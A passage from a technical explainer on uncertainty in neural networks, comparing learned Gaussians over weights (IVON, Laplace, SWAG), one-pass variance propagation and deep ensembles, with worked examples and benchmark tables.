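| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.30 → 77.46 | 0.884 → 0.869 | 0.035 → 0.022 |
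| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.17 → 94.32 | 0.305 → 0.175 | 0.045 → 0.010 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.51 → 75.14 | 1.284 → 0.912 | 0.152 → 0.021 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 72.67 → 73.68 | 1.118 → 0.940 | 0.119 → 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 62.41 → 62.68 | 1.776 → 1.528 | 0.150 → 0.019 |
| ResNet-20, TinyImageNet | 50.71 → 50.85 | 2.014 → 2.017 | 0.020 → 0.060 |

Averaging over draws adds at most about one percentage point of accuracy. It mainly improves the predicted probabilities, most of all where the mean weights are badly calibrated. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the mean weights had a worse NLL than a network trained with SGD (1.284 against 1.083), so IVON's advantage in that case comes entirely from the draws.

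The ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet is an exception. It has only 272,000 weights, and the predictions from its mean weights were already well calibrated. Averaging tends to lower confidence, and here it probably made the network underconfident. Shen and colleagues tuned the settings for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and kept them for all the other CIFAR and TinyImageNet runs, so the width of q may not have suited this dataset.

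Averaging over draws did more harm in a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, trained to classify film reviews. Accuracy fell from 89.55% with the mean weights to 87.73% with 64 draws, and the NLL rose from 0.428 to 0.568. On a news dataset, the same kind of network gained almost nothing from averaging. It is therefore worth comparing the mean weights with averaged draws on held-out data before using 64 passes for each prediction.

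With a Laplace approximation, even a very large number of draws can give poor predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trace this to the usual approximation of the Hessian, which in effect replaces the network with a linearised one, whose outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. The resulting Gaussian suits the linearised network, but weights drawn from it can fit badly when used in the original. Immer and colleagues recommend using the linearised network for prediction too.

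Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, provide evidence for this from 11 small regression datasets. They took 1,000 draws from a full-covariance Laplace Gaussian, so sampling error can't explain much of the result. The linearised network had a better NLL than the draws on all 11 datasets, including 0.32 against 1.61 on one with 1,030 examples. IVON is less exposed to this mismatch because it computes its training gradients at draws in the original network.

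### Separating weight uncertainty from data noise

The entropy split described by Valdenegro-Toro requires only the S lists of probabilities. In the yes/no example, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.623 bits. The entropies of the individual draws average 0.545 bits, which counts as data noise, and the remaining 0.078 bits count as uncertainty about the weights.

The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the label is expected to reveal about the weights. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), researchers introduced it in 2011 to choose which examples to label next. It favours inputs with high disagreement over those that are merely noisy.

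Using only a few draws underestimates the disagreement. With a single draw it is always zero, and in the example four draws give on average about 0.057 of the 0.078 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement between N predictions also cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of N or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Two draws can therefore show at most 1 bit of disagreement, even with 1,000 classes.

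Christensen and colleagues identify a further problem for confident networks. Suppose that four of five draws give "cat" a probability of 1 for a photograph, and the fifth gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The average for "cat" is 0.98, and splitting the uncertainty gives 0.094 bits of data noise and 0.048 bits of disagreement. With many more draws, the same average could arise if 2% of them gave "dog" a probability of 1 and the rest gave "cat" a probability of 1, and then all 0.141 bits would be disagreement. Five draws cannot represent that case, because a single draw makes up 20% of the average. A small disagreement between five draws therefore always comes with some apparent data noise. Christensen and colleagues find that the problem affects predictions with data noise of up to 1/N bits, where N is the number of draws. They prove their description of this range's boundary for two classes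 and conjecture it for more.

The limit comes from arithmetic and applies to any set of predictions. Christensen and colleagues observed it in independently trained networks and in networks with random parts switched off at test time. In their tests, the share of total uncertainty due to disagreement fell to about 20% in the largest networks and rose when they averaged more predictions. The data-noise term was often better than disagreement at detecting images from classes missing from the training set, the opposite of what the interpretation implies.

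Other results also count against reading the two terms as independent measurements. *Not Just How Much, But Where* cites a 2024 benchmark in which they had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 across methods. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists theoretical objections, including that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses variances instead. For a class with probability p in each draw, that split is

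variance of the label = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

In the yes/no example, this gives 0.131 = 0.116 + 0.016, apart from rounding. Disagreement makes up 12% of the total, about the same share as with entropies.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, applied the entropy split to draws from IVON and from a last-layer Laplace approximation. They trained small transformers to infer a rule of modular arithmetic from solved examples in the input. Disagreement, which can be measured without labels, dropped sharply in networks trained on at least 256 different rules, which was also where the networks began to handle new rules. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the answers in the solved examples with random ones, both terms rose, so the split did not assign the added noise to the data alone. Disagreement rose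 more for Laplace than for IVON.

### One pass instead of many

A network can also process the whole Gaussian at once, by passing on a mean and a variance for every intermediate number. For one weight W and one input x, both random and independent, and a bias b, the output of Wx + b has

mean = m_W m_x + m_b

variance = (v_W + m_W²) v_x + v_W m_x² + v_b

where m and v are the means and variances. A weight of 0.5 ± 0.1 and an input of 2 ± 0.2, with no bias, give an output with mean 1 and variance 0.0504, or 1 ± 0.22. A layer with many inputs adds up such terms.

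The nonlinear functions between the layers are harder, so Li and colleagues replace each with a linear approximation around the mean of its input. The means then match those of the mean-weight network until the last layer, and only the variances carry information about q. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, their method and 50 draws from an IVON Gaussian both had an accuracy of 88.5%, but their method had a lower NLL (0.451 against 0.568). However, they scaled the variance of their predictions to fit held-out data and did not describe a similar correction for the draws, so part of the gain may come from the scaling.

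Wieczorek and colleagues' Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) accounts for how the variances affect the means. For example, the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the straight-line approach passes on a mean of 0, but the true mean of the output is 0.40. CVP uses such Gaussian averages instead. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) supports this choice. On two small regression problems, matching the means and variances exactly came closer to the result of many draws than the other approximations it tested. Some error remained because the product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian.

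CVP also has a new rule for normalisation layers, which divide a layer's numbers by their own spread. Uncertain numbers are more spread out than their means, so CVP divides by the expected spread:

expected squared spread = squared spread of the means + (1 − 1/D) × average variance

where D is the number of values in the layer. If the means have a squared spread of 1 and the average variance is 0.5, a wide layer shrinks its means by about 18% more than the mean-weight network would.

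At the end, CVP has a Gaussian for each score. It can draw cheaply from these Gaussians and average the softmax outputs, since this does not involve running the network again. For a yes/no classifier, there is a well-known approximation with no draws at all:

average probability ≈ sigmoid(mean/√(1 + π × variance/8))

With mean 2 and variance 1, it gives 0.845, which agrees with the full average to three decimals.

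CVP ignores correlations between the intermediate numbers, and the resulting errors build up over many layers. To correct them, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variances at key layers by factors fit on held-out data. The table also includes temperature scaling, a simpler correction that divides all the scores of the mean-weight network by one fitted constant. The last column gives the largest share of inputs the network could answer, taking its most confident answers first, with at most 1% of those answers wrong.

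| Data and network | Method | Relative time | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.035 | 23.7% |
| | Temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.013 | 23.5% |
| | 4 draws | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 0.016 | 23.0% |
| | Li and colleagues | 2.6 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.014 | 23.3% |
| | CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 0.014 | 23.8% |
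| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | Mean weights | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.49 | 0.046 | 52.8% |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.47 | 0.028 | 51.9% |
| | 4 draws | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 0.020 | 56.0% |
| | Li and colleagues | 2.3 | 87.2% | 0.48 | 0.030 | 51.3% |
| | CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0.019 | 56.9% |

The earlier one-pass method does no better here than temperature scaling, which needs no extra computation. CVP does better than both on accuracy, NLL and the share of inputs answered. On ImageNet, its accuracy and NLL are about the same as the 77.46% and 0.869 that Shen and colleagues got from 64 draws with the same trained networks. CVP's advantage is larger on questions about pairs of photographs, where it lets the network answer 14.6% of inputs at an error rate of 0.5%, compared with 8.5% for the mean weights and 14.0% for four draws. On another set of questions about images, averaging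 four draws gives better calibrated predictions than CVP in both tests.

Much of the improvement depends on the fitted factors. Averaged over six benchmarks, CVP had a loss of 1.33 with them and 1.36 without, the same as four uncorrected draws. A fairer test would apply a similar correction to the draws. CVP also roughly doubles the memory needed for a pass, because it stores a variance for every intermediate number. Wieczorek and colleagues have tried it only on Gaussians learned with IVON, and not yet on networks that generate text one token at a time.

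## Averaging a fixed set of independently trained networks

A deep ensemble, or fixed ensemble, uses several independently trained networks, called members, instead of a learned Gaussian. The members' weights don't change after training. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which were harder to implement and slower to train.

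### The procedure

All members have the same architecture and train on the whole dataset. The loss is a proper scoring rule, usually the NLL. Each member starts from its own random weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. At prediction time, every member processes the input, and the ensemble averages the M lists of class probabilities with equal weight:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x,wₘ)

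Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5 networks as a default. Their method also includes an optional step, adversarial training, which adds inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. Fort and colleagues omit this step and vary only the training runs.

For regression, each member outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, so the average is a mixture of Gaussians. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. If two members predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 3 with a variance of 2. Half of that variance is the data noise each member predicts, and the other half comes from the difference between their means.

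An older way to make ensemble members differ is bagging, which trains each network on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the dataset leaves out any given example with probability about 0.37, so each network trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and Hauptvogel and Igel later found the same. Neural networks usually lose more from the missing data than they gain from the added variety.

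### Where the variety comes from

Members trained on the same data differ because the loss has many basins, and which one a run ends in depends on chance. Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately, and found that both changed the predictions but the starting weights mattered more. Data order had a larger effect at high learning rates, where the gradients are noisier. Even runs with the same starting weights and the same batches gave different predictions on GPUs, though on Google's TPUs they always produced the same network.

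Draws from a Gaussian around one solution differ much less than independently trained networks do. Fort and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and compared five predictions per method on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Disagreement, measured by how far the predictions diverged from their average, was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.087 for draws from a Gaussian with five correlated directions and 0.034 for draws from a diagonal Gaussian. They fitted these Gaussians to the weights late in a single run, much as SWAG does, so the figures do not carry over directly to IVON.

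Wider Gaussians would produce more disagreement but reduce accuracy. When Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy, independent networks had a better trade-off between the two than any way of sampling around one solution. The gap was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

Independently trained networks still share many of their errors. If five classifiers were each wrong on 7% of inputs and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on at most 0.3%. Averaging predictions lowered the error rate of Lion and colleagues' five ResNet-20s only from 7.0% to 5.6%.

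### The averaging gain

The log loss of an ensemble is never higher than the mean log loss of its members. To see why, let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the correct answer, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. The ratios pₘ/p̄ average exactly 1. Since log r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r, the average of their logarithms is at most 0. Call minus this average G. Then

(1/M) Σₘ (−log pₘ) = −log p̄ + G, where G = −(1/M) Σₘ log(pₘ/p̄) ≥ 0

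The left side is the members' mean loss, −log p̄ is the loss of the averaged prediction, and G is the gain from averaging. G is zero only if all members give the correct answer the same probability, so it measures their disagreement. For two members that give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the numbers are:

| | Probability of the correct answer | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.1054 |
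| Second member | 0.5 | 0.6931 |
| Mean of the two losses | | 0.3993 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.7 | 0.3567 |
| Gain G | | 0.0426 |

The first member alone does better than the averaged prediction here, because averaging is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the members' mean performance. But over a whole test set, ensembles tend to beat even their best member, according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses them to forecast El Niño. One reason is that different members often do best on different inputs.

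The size of the gain depends on the loss and the averaging method. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give a version of the identity for the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging the scores before the softmax. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, show that for the Brier score the gain equals the variance of the members' predictions. The table applies all three versions to the same two members on a yes/no question, with the Brier score summed over both classes.

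| Method and loss | Gain if the members gave the correct answer 0.9 and 0.5 | Gain if they gave it 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, log loss | 0.043 | 0.294 |
| Average scores, log loss | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Average probabilities, Brier score | 0.080 | 0.080 |

With averaged probabilities and the log loss, the gain is largest when a member is confidently wrong.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1 to the correct answer to a yes/no question, two of them are right, but their average is about 0.37, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

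Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, use the identity to split a network's error into two parts. They study networks that take a whole table of data as input and learn, from millions of synthetic tables, to output a posterior predictive directly. When error is measured as distance from that target, the members' mean error equals the error of their average plus a disagreement term. Averaging removes the disagreement and leaves the error that all members share. Only the disagreement can be measured without labels, and G is zero even when five members confidently agree on the same wrong answer.

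The identity also does not compare an ensemble with a larger single network. Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one wider network had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images.

### Where the weights come from and whether they change

The identity holds for any set of predictions, including those from networks whose weights are drawn from a learned Gaussian. The two kinds of average differ in whether the weights come from one Gaussian or from separate training runs. This difference is separate from whether the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

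| | Same weights for every input | New weights for each input |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Draw S sets once and store them | Draw S new sets each time |
| Separate training runs | Fixed ensemble | Train M new networks each time, which is far too expensive |

Drawing 20 sets of weights from q and saving them produces networks that are fixed but not independently trained. They lie around one solution and disagree as little as 20 fresh draws would.

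Published classifications often combine the two distinctions. Gillis and Trappenberg separate "explicit members", whose weights are fixed at prediction time, from sampling at prediction time. Their explicit members include snapshot ensembles, which save one network at several points of a single training run while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. They note that these snapshots typically stay in one basin. They also include BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weight matrices and differ only by small multiplicative adjustments. According to work they cite, BatchEnsemble members make nearly identical predictions.

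One can also add randomness to a fixed ensemble by picking one member at random for each input. Hauptvogel and Igel call this a Gibbs classifier. Its expected log loss is the members' mean loss, so it loses the whole gain from averaging. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its expected loss is 0.399, compared with 0.357 for the average. Drawing fresh weights likewise helps only when one averages the predictions from several sets.

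### What more draws and more members converge to

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, note that averaging over draws and averaging over members are very similar computations. An average over draws estimates an integral that nobody can compute. An average over members is exact if one treats the ensemble as a distribution with probability 1/M on each member. But that distribution changes whenever someone trains another member. To find out where a growing ensemble is heading, it helps to treat each member as a random sample from r(w), the distribution of final weights that the training procedure produces over all random starts and data orders. The two limits are then

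(1/S) Σₛ p(y|x,wₛ) → ∫ p(y|x,w) q(w) dw as S grows

(1/M) Σₘ p(y|x,wₘ) → ∫ p(y|x,w) r(w) dw as M grows

The posterior predictive averages predictions over p(w|D) instead of q or r. Drawing more samples from q reduces the sampling error but not any error in q itself, and adding ensemble members doesn't reduce any difference between r and the posterior.

The three weight settings in the earlier tumour example gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the posterior predictive was 0.67. Suppose each setting stands for a different basin. If q is a narrow Gaussian in the first basin, the average over draws from q converges to 0.9. If 20% of training runs end in the first basin, 70% in the second and 10% in the third, the prediction of a growing ensemble converges to 0.62. The prediction of a five-member ensemble would typically differ from that limit by about 0.08. In this example, the ensemble's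 limit is closer to the posterior predictive than the limit for q is, but with other proportions it could be further away.

Ordinary training does not control what proportion of the networks reach each low-loss setting of the weights. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating training as a search for a distribution over weights with the lowest expected loss. If two settings tie for the lowest loss, a 90/10 split between them is as good as an even one. Adding a suitable penalty for moving away from a prior, such as the KL term in the variational objective, makes the best distribution unique. A standard ensemble has no such penalty, so the random starts and the optimiser determine the proportions. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) also warns that exploring several basins does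 not guarantee sampling from the right distribution.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) considers infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, a well-understood family of distributions over functions. Even at infinite width, an ensemble trained with squared error does not sample from a Gaussian-process posterior. Adding a random, untrained function to each member, as the paper proposes, gives the ensemble a posterior interpretation. This does not settle whether ordinary ensembles come close enough to the posterior to count as Bayesian.

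In experiments, extra draws eventually stopped helping. Jordahn and colleagues found that the log score of their ensembles of Gaussians had levelled off by 200 draws. For the table-reading networks, Hülskamp and colleagues got most of IVON's benefit from eight draws. On tables with 10,000 rows, about ten times as many as in training, averaging over even 64 draws gave no better predictions than using the mean weights.

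More training data also affects the two averages differently. With λ = N, a learned Gaussian gets narrower as N grows, so its draws become more alike. Hauptvogel and Igel point out that the exact posterior also concentrates on a single model as the data grow. The theorem they rely on assumes that different weights always give different functions, which is false for neural networks.

Disagreement between independent runs can persist much longer as training data grows. Hülskamp and colleagues trained sets of four small networks on increasing numbers of synthetic tables. The error due to limited data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables. But beyond roughly 10,000 tables, the rate at which two networks chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. They kept the number of training steps constant, so longer training might have reduced the disagreement further.

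### Costs

For a network with P weights, the costs are:

| Method | Training runs | Stored numbers | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| M independently trained members | M | MP | M |
| S draws from a diagonal Gaussian | 1 | 2P | S |
| S draws from SWAG with rank R | 1, plus a phase for recording weights | (R + 2)P | S |
| S stored draws from either Gaussian | 1 | SP | S |

The rank R, written K earlier, is the number of deviations that SWAG stores. For a ResNet-50, a five-member ensemble stores 128 million numbers, a diagonal Gaussian 51 million and SWAG with rank 20 about 563 million. SWAG can take more storage than an ensemble, although Maddox and colleagues note that the extra vectors don't have to be kept in GPU memory. Drawing a sample also takes longer with SWAG, because each draw adds up R deviations for every weight.

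Gillis and Trappenberg say that a variational network takes twice as much computation to train as an ordinary one. That estimate is too high for IVON, which took at most 23% longer than AdamW in timings by Shen and colleagues. Training a five-member ensemble takes five times as much computation as training one network, but it can take less than five times as long because the members can train independently on separate machines. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size networks in parallel, each for 27.5% of the steps used for the official version. This took about 37% of the official training time, but 2.2 times as many steps in total.

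The number of predictions determines which method takes less computation overall. If training on one example takes as much computation as three forward passes, training a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs takes as much as 384 million forward passes. An ensemble of five needs four more training runs than a single Gaussian, but each prediction takes five forward passes instead of the 64 needed for 64 draws. The ensemble therefore takes less total computation after about 26 million predictions. With five draws instead of 64, the Gaussian would always take less computation, but so few draws can predict worse than the mean weights alone.

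### Repeatability and shared weights

A fixed ensemble gives the same prediction each time it processes the same input, apart from hardware rounding differences, while an average over fresh draws varies from run to run. In the earlier yes/no example, where the full average was 0.84, two separate averages over 16 draws would typically differ by about 0.04. That is enough to change a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 0.85.

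Storing S random seeds with the Gaussian makes the draws repeatable, because a random number generator started from the same seed produces the same numbers. The seeds take much less memory than S full sets of weights. This removes the variation between repeated predictions but not the sampling error, so an unlucky set of draws gives the same inaccurate prediction every time.

Given the GPU results of Fort and colleagues, retraining an ensemble with the same seeds may still produce different members. Keeping the trained weights is the safest way to preserve the original ensemble's predictions.

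Whether inputs share the same weight draws also matters when predicting several outcomes together. For a single input, new and reused draws have the same expected average. Suppose half the draws give each of two patients a 0.9 probability of having a disease, and the other half give each a 0.1 probability. The average for each patient is 0.5. If both patients share the same draws, the probability that both have the disease is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. Multiplying the patients' separate averages gives 0.25, because this treats the uncertainty about the weights as independent between them.

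A fixed ensemble applies the same members to every input, so one can multiply each member's probabilities across inputs before averaging over members. Draws from a Gaussian allow this too, provided that one applies each draw to all the inputs before taking the next. Maddox and colleagues use this order with SWAG, where recomputing the batch normalisation averages for a new draw at every input would be very slow.

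If one reuses the same weight draws for every test input, their errors do not average out over the test set as they would with fresh draws for each input. The same is true of the members of an ensemble. The test score of one trained ensemble therefore depends partly on chance in its M training runs, and testing on more inputs does not remove this effect.

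## What a single Gaussian keeps and loses of the true posterior

Drawing more weight samples reduces the sampling error but not any difference between the learned Gaussian and the true posterior. The Gaussian keeps the posterior's width around one solution, which shows how tightly the training data constrain each weight. It loses the other basins, any curvature in the region of good weights, and usually the correlations between weights.

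### What it keeps, and when it is exact

In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s² and each weight has a zero-mean normal prior with variance v, the log posterior is exactly quadratic. The posterior is then itself a Gaussian, and both the variational objective and the Laplace approximation recover it if q may have a full covariance matrix. For a single weight and inputs x₁ to x_N,

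1/σ² = Σₙ xₙ²/s² + 1/v

With 24 examples at x = 1 and both variances equal to 1, σ is 0.2. If the input is 0 in every example, the data contain no information about the weight, and σ stays at 1, the width of the prior. In a deep network, the curvature h in IVON's formula for σ corresponds to the sum over the data.

These local widths contain usable information. Shen and colleagues merged five language models, each fine-tuned on a different text classification task, by counting each model's weights more heavily where its own data had constrained them more tightly. With IVON's curvature estimates, the merged model averaged 94.0% accuracy over the five tasks, compared with 93.9% for an existing method that needs an extra pass through the training data.

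### The basins it leaves out

The variational objective measures the mismatch between the Gaussian q and the posterior by averaging over draws from q. It therefore heavily penalises q for producing draws where the posterior density is almost zero, but not for missing regions where the density is high. A Gaussian wide enough to cover two basins would put many of its draws on the low-density barrier between them, so the optimiser fits q to only one basin.

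This does no harm if the other basins are relabelled copies of the same function. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that such copies come from reordering ordinary neurons, the channels of image networks, or the attention heads of transformers. Suppose the posterior consists of the 16! (about 21 trillion) well-separated copies that a 16-neuron layer allows, and q matches one of them perfectly. Every copy makes the same predictions, so the average over q equals the posterior predictive, even though the divergence from the posterior is large, at log(16!), or 30.7. A Gaussian centred on the mean of all the copies would be much worse, because it would give every neuron in the layer the same mean weights.

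Leaving out basins matters when they contain different functions. In the tumour example, a Gaussian in the first basin gives a probability of 0.9, while the posterior predictive probability is 0.67.

Real networks have both kinds of basin, in unknown proportions. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rossi, Singh and Hannagan reordered the neurons of separately trained diagonal Gaussians to match. The barrier between their averaged predictions almost disappeared, and they conjectured that relabelling accounts for the barriers between variational solutions in general. But a low barrier only shows that the Gaussians in between predict well, and the two at the ends may still make different predictions. The ResNet-20s that Lion and colleagues aligned, and the gain from averaging independent networks, are evidence that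 some basins differ by more than the order of their neurons.

### The correlations it drops

Most large-scale methods use a diagonal Gaussian, which also loses information within the basin it covers. Suppose the exact posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Both diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are then 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. For a diagonal Gaussian, these entries determine the variances that optimize the variational objective, which are 1/5.26 = 0.19 for each weight. This is the variance one weight would have if the other were known exactly.

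Linear regression produces this posterior if the prior variance is 1.9 and the two inputs have opposite signs and equal size in every training example. The data then determine the difference between the weights but not their sum.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Diagonal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Prediction for inputs (1, −1), as in training | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Prediction for inputs (1, 1), unlike training | 3.80 | 0.38 |

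The diagonal Gaussian understates the variance of each weight but overstates the predictive variance for familiar inputs. For the unfamiliar input, its predictive variance is a tenth of the correct value. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that excess predictive variance also occurs more generally, contrary to the common assumption that variational methods are simply overconfident.

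SWAG keeps some of these correlations. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learns diagonal Gaussians over their entries. Weights computed from the same entry then vary together. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and thin matrices 20 columns wide, this takes 80,000 numbers instead of 2 million. However, every draw is a matrix of rank 20 or less, so q gives zero probability to almost all weight matrices.

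### How far a draw lands from the mean

If all P weights have the same width σ, a draw lies at a distance of about σ√P from the mean weights.

| Network | Weights | Distance if σ = 0.001 | Distance if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 272,000 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 5.1 | 51 |
| GPT-2, largest version trained with IVON | 773 million | 28 | 278 |

The distance from a draw to the mean hardly varies. For the ResNet-50 with σ = 0.01, its standard deviation is only 0.007, so practically every draw lies in a thin shell about 51 units from the mean. The density of q is highest at the mean, but draws practically never land near it.

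Whether such a draw still fits the data depends on how many weights the data determine. If the loss is quadratic and λ = N, sampling a weight with standard deviation σ and curvature h adds ½Nhσ² to the total training loss on average. With IVON's σ, this is about ½ if h is much larger than the weight decay δ, and almost zero if h is much smaller. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 determined all of them, a draw would add about 110 to the loss per image, while guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The increase stays below 0.1 per image only if the data determine fewer than about 10,000 weights.

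Dropping correlations makes this constraint tighter. Suppose the data determine only the sum of 100 weights, but do so very precisely. The exact posterior varies freely in the other 99 directions, and its draws add ½ to the total loss. A diagonal Gaussian cannot keep the sum nearly fixed while the individual weights vary widely, so it has to be narrow in all 100 weights, and its draws add 50 to the total loss.

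### Curved sets of equivalent weights

Even a Gaussian with all its correlations is symmetric about straight lines, whereas sets of equivalent weights are often curved. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use a network with two weights:

f(x) = w₁ · max(0, w₂x)

Dividing w₁ by any positive number and multiplying w₂ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For positive w₂, only the product w₁w₂ matters, so the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function, as do all other positive weights on the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

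Suppose the data determine that the product of two weights is 1, and training ends at (1, 1). Points on the tangent to the curve of correct solutions there have weights (1 + t, 1 − t), whose product is 1 − t². The squared error of the product is t⁴, which has no curvature at t = 0, so a full-covariance Laplace Gaussian has the same width as the prior in this direction. With a prior variance of 1, a draw one standard deviation away along the tangent has a product of 0.5 and gives half the correct output.

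Large networks have many such directions. The ResNet-18 produces 500,000 outputs on the CIFAR-10 training images, ten for each image. Very small steps along at least 10.5 million independent directions in its weight space therefore leave all these outputs unchanged. Roy and colleagues show that the Laplace Gaussian's spread in these directions comes entirely from the prior. Larger steps along them change the original network's training predictions, whereas steps of any size leave the linearised network's unchanged. This explains why Immer and colleagues got better predictions from the linearised network.

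Roy and colleagues also built a sampler that takes many small random steps, moving only in directions that change the training predictions and recomputing those directions after every step. They tested it with a 44,000-weight network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and with a 270,000-weight ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
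| Laplace draws in the original network | 14.6% | 3.81 | 71.7% | 1.00 |
| Laplace with the linearised network | 92.6% | 0.31 | 86.3% | 0.61 |
| Roy and colleagues' sampler | 98.7% | 0.04 | 90.5% | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary draws were usable only because Roy and colleagues chose a much narrower prior. More training data also reduced the problem, as their explanation predicts, because additional data leaves fewer directions undetermined. The new sampler is slow. Søren Hauberg, one of its inventors, said in *Bayesian deep learning*, an August 2026 lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, that it takes too much computation to be worth using and that his group does not currently recommend its own methods.

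Hauberg also objects that a Gaussian over weights assigns different densities to weights that give the same function. With a mean of (1, 1) and a width of 0.5 for both weights, the density at (2, 0.5) is a twelfth of the density at (1, 1). The objection is fair, but it also applies partly to the exact posterior, because the usual Gaussian prior varies along the curve even though the likelihood is constant. With a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior density at (2, 0.5) is about a third of that at (1, 1).

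IVON makes the opposite error to Laplace. For the two-weight network, the squared error of the product averages 2σ² + σ⁴ over q, so IVON keeps σ small and covers only a short piece of the curve. Leaving out the rest does no harm if the weights there give the same output as the covered ones for every input. But Hauberg points out that many directions in a real network preserve the outputs only on the training data. A Gaussian that is narrow in these directions understates the uncertainty about new inputs.

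### Uncertainty between clusters of data

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that diagonal Gaussians can have this problem however well one trains them, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. If a straight line through the origin joins two inputs on opposite sides of it, then at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs, the variance of the output is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it cannot exceed about 0.14 at such a point, however far apart the inputs are. A similar bound holds for some lines that miss the origin.

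*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses an example with two hidden neurons and two data points to show why correlations between weights matter. Functions drawn from the exact posterior all pass close to both points but bend at different places between them. Several weights have to change together to move a bend and keep the function close to both points. Weights sampled independently cannot do this, so any randomness that would move the bend also spoils the fit at the data.

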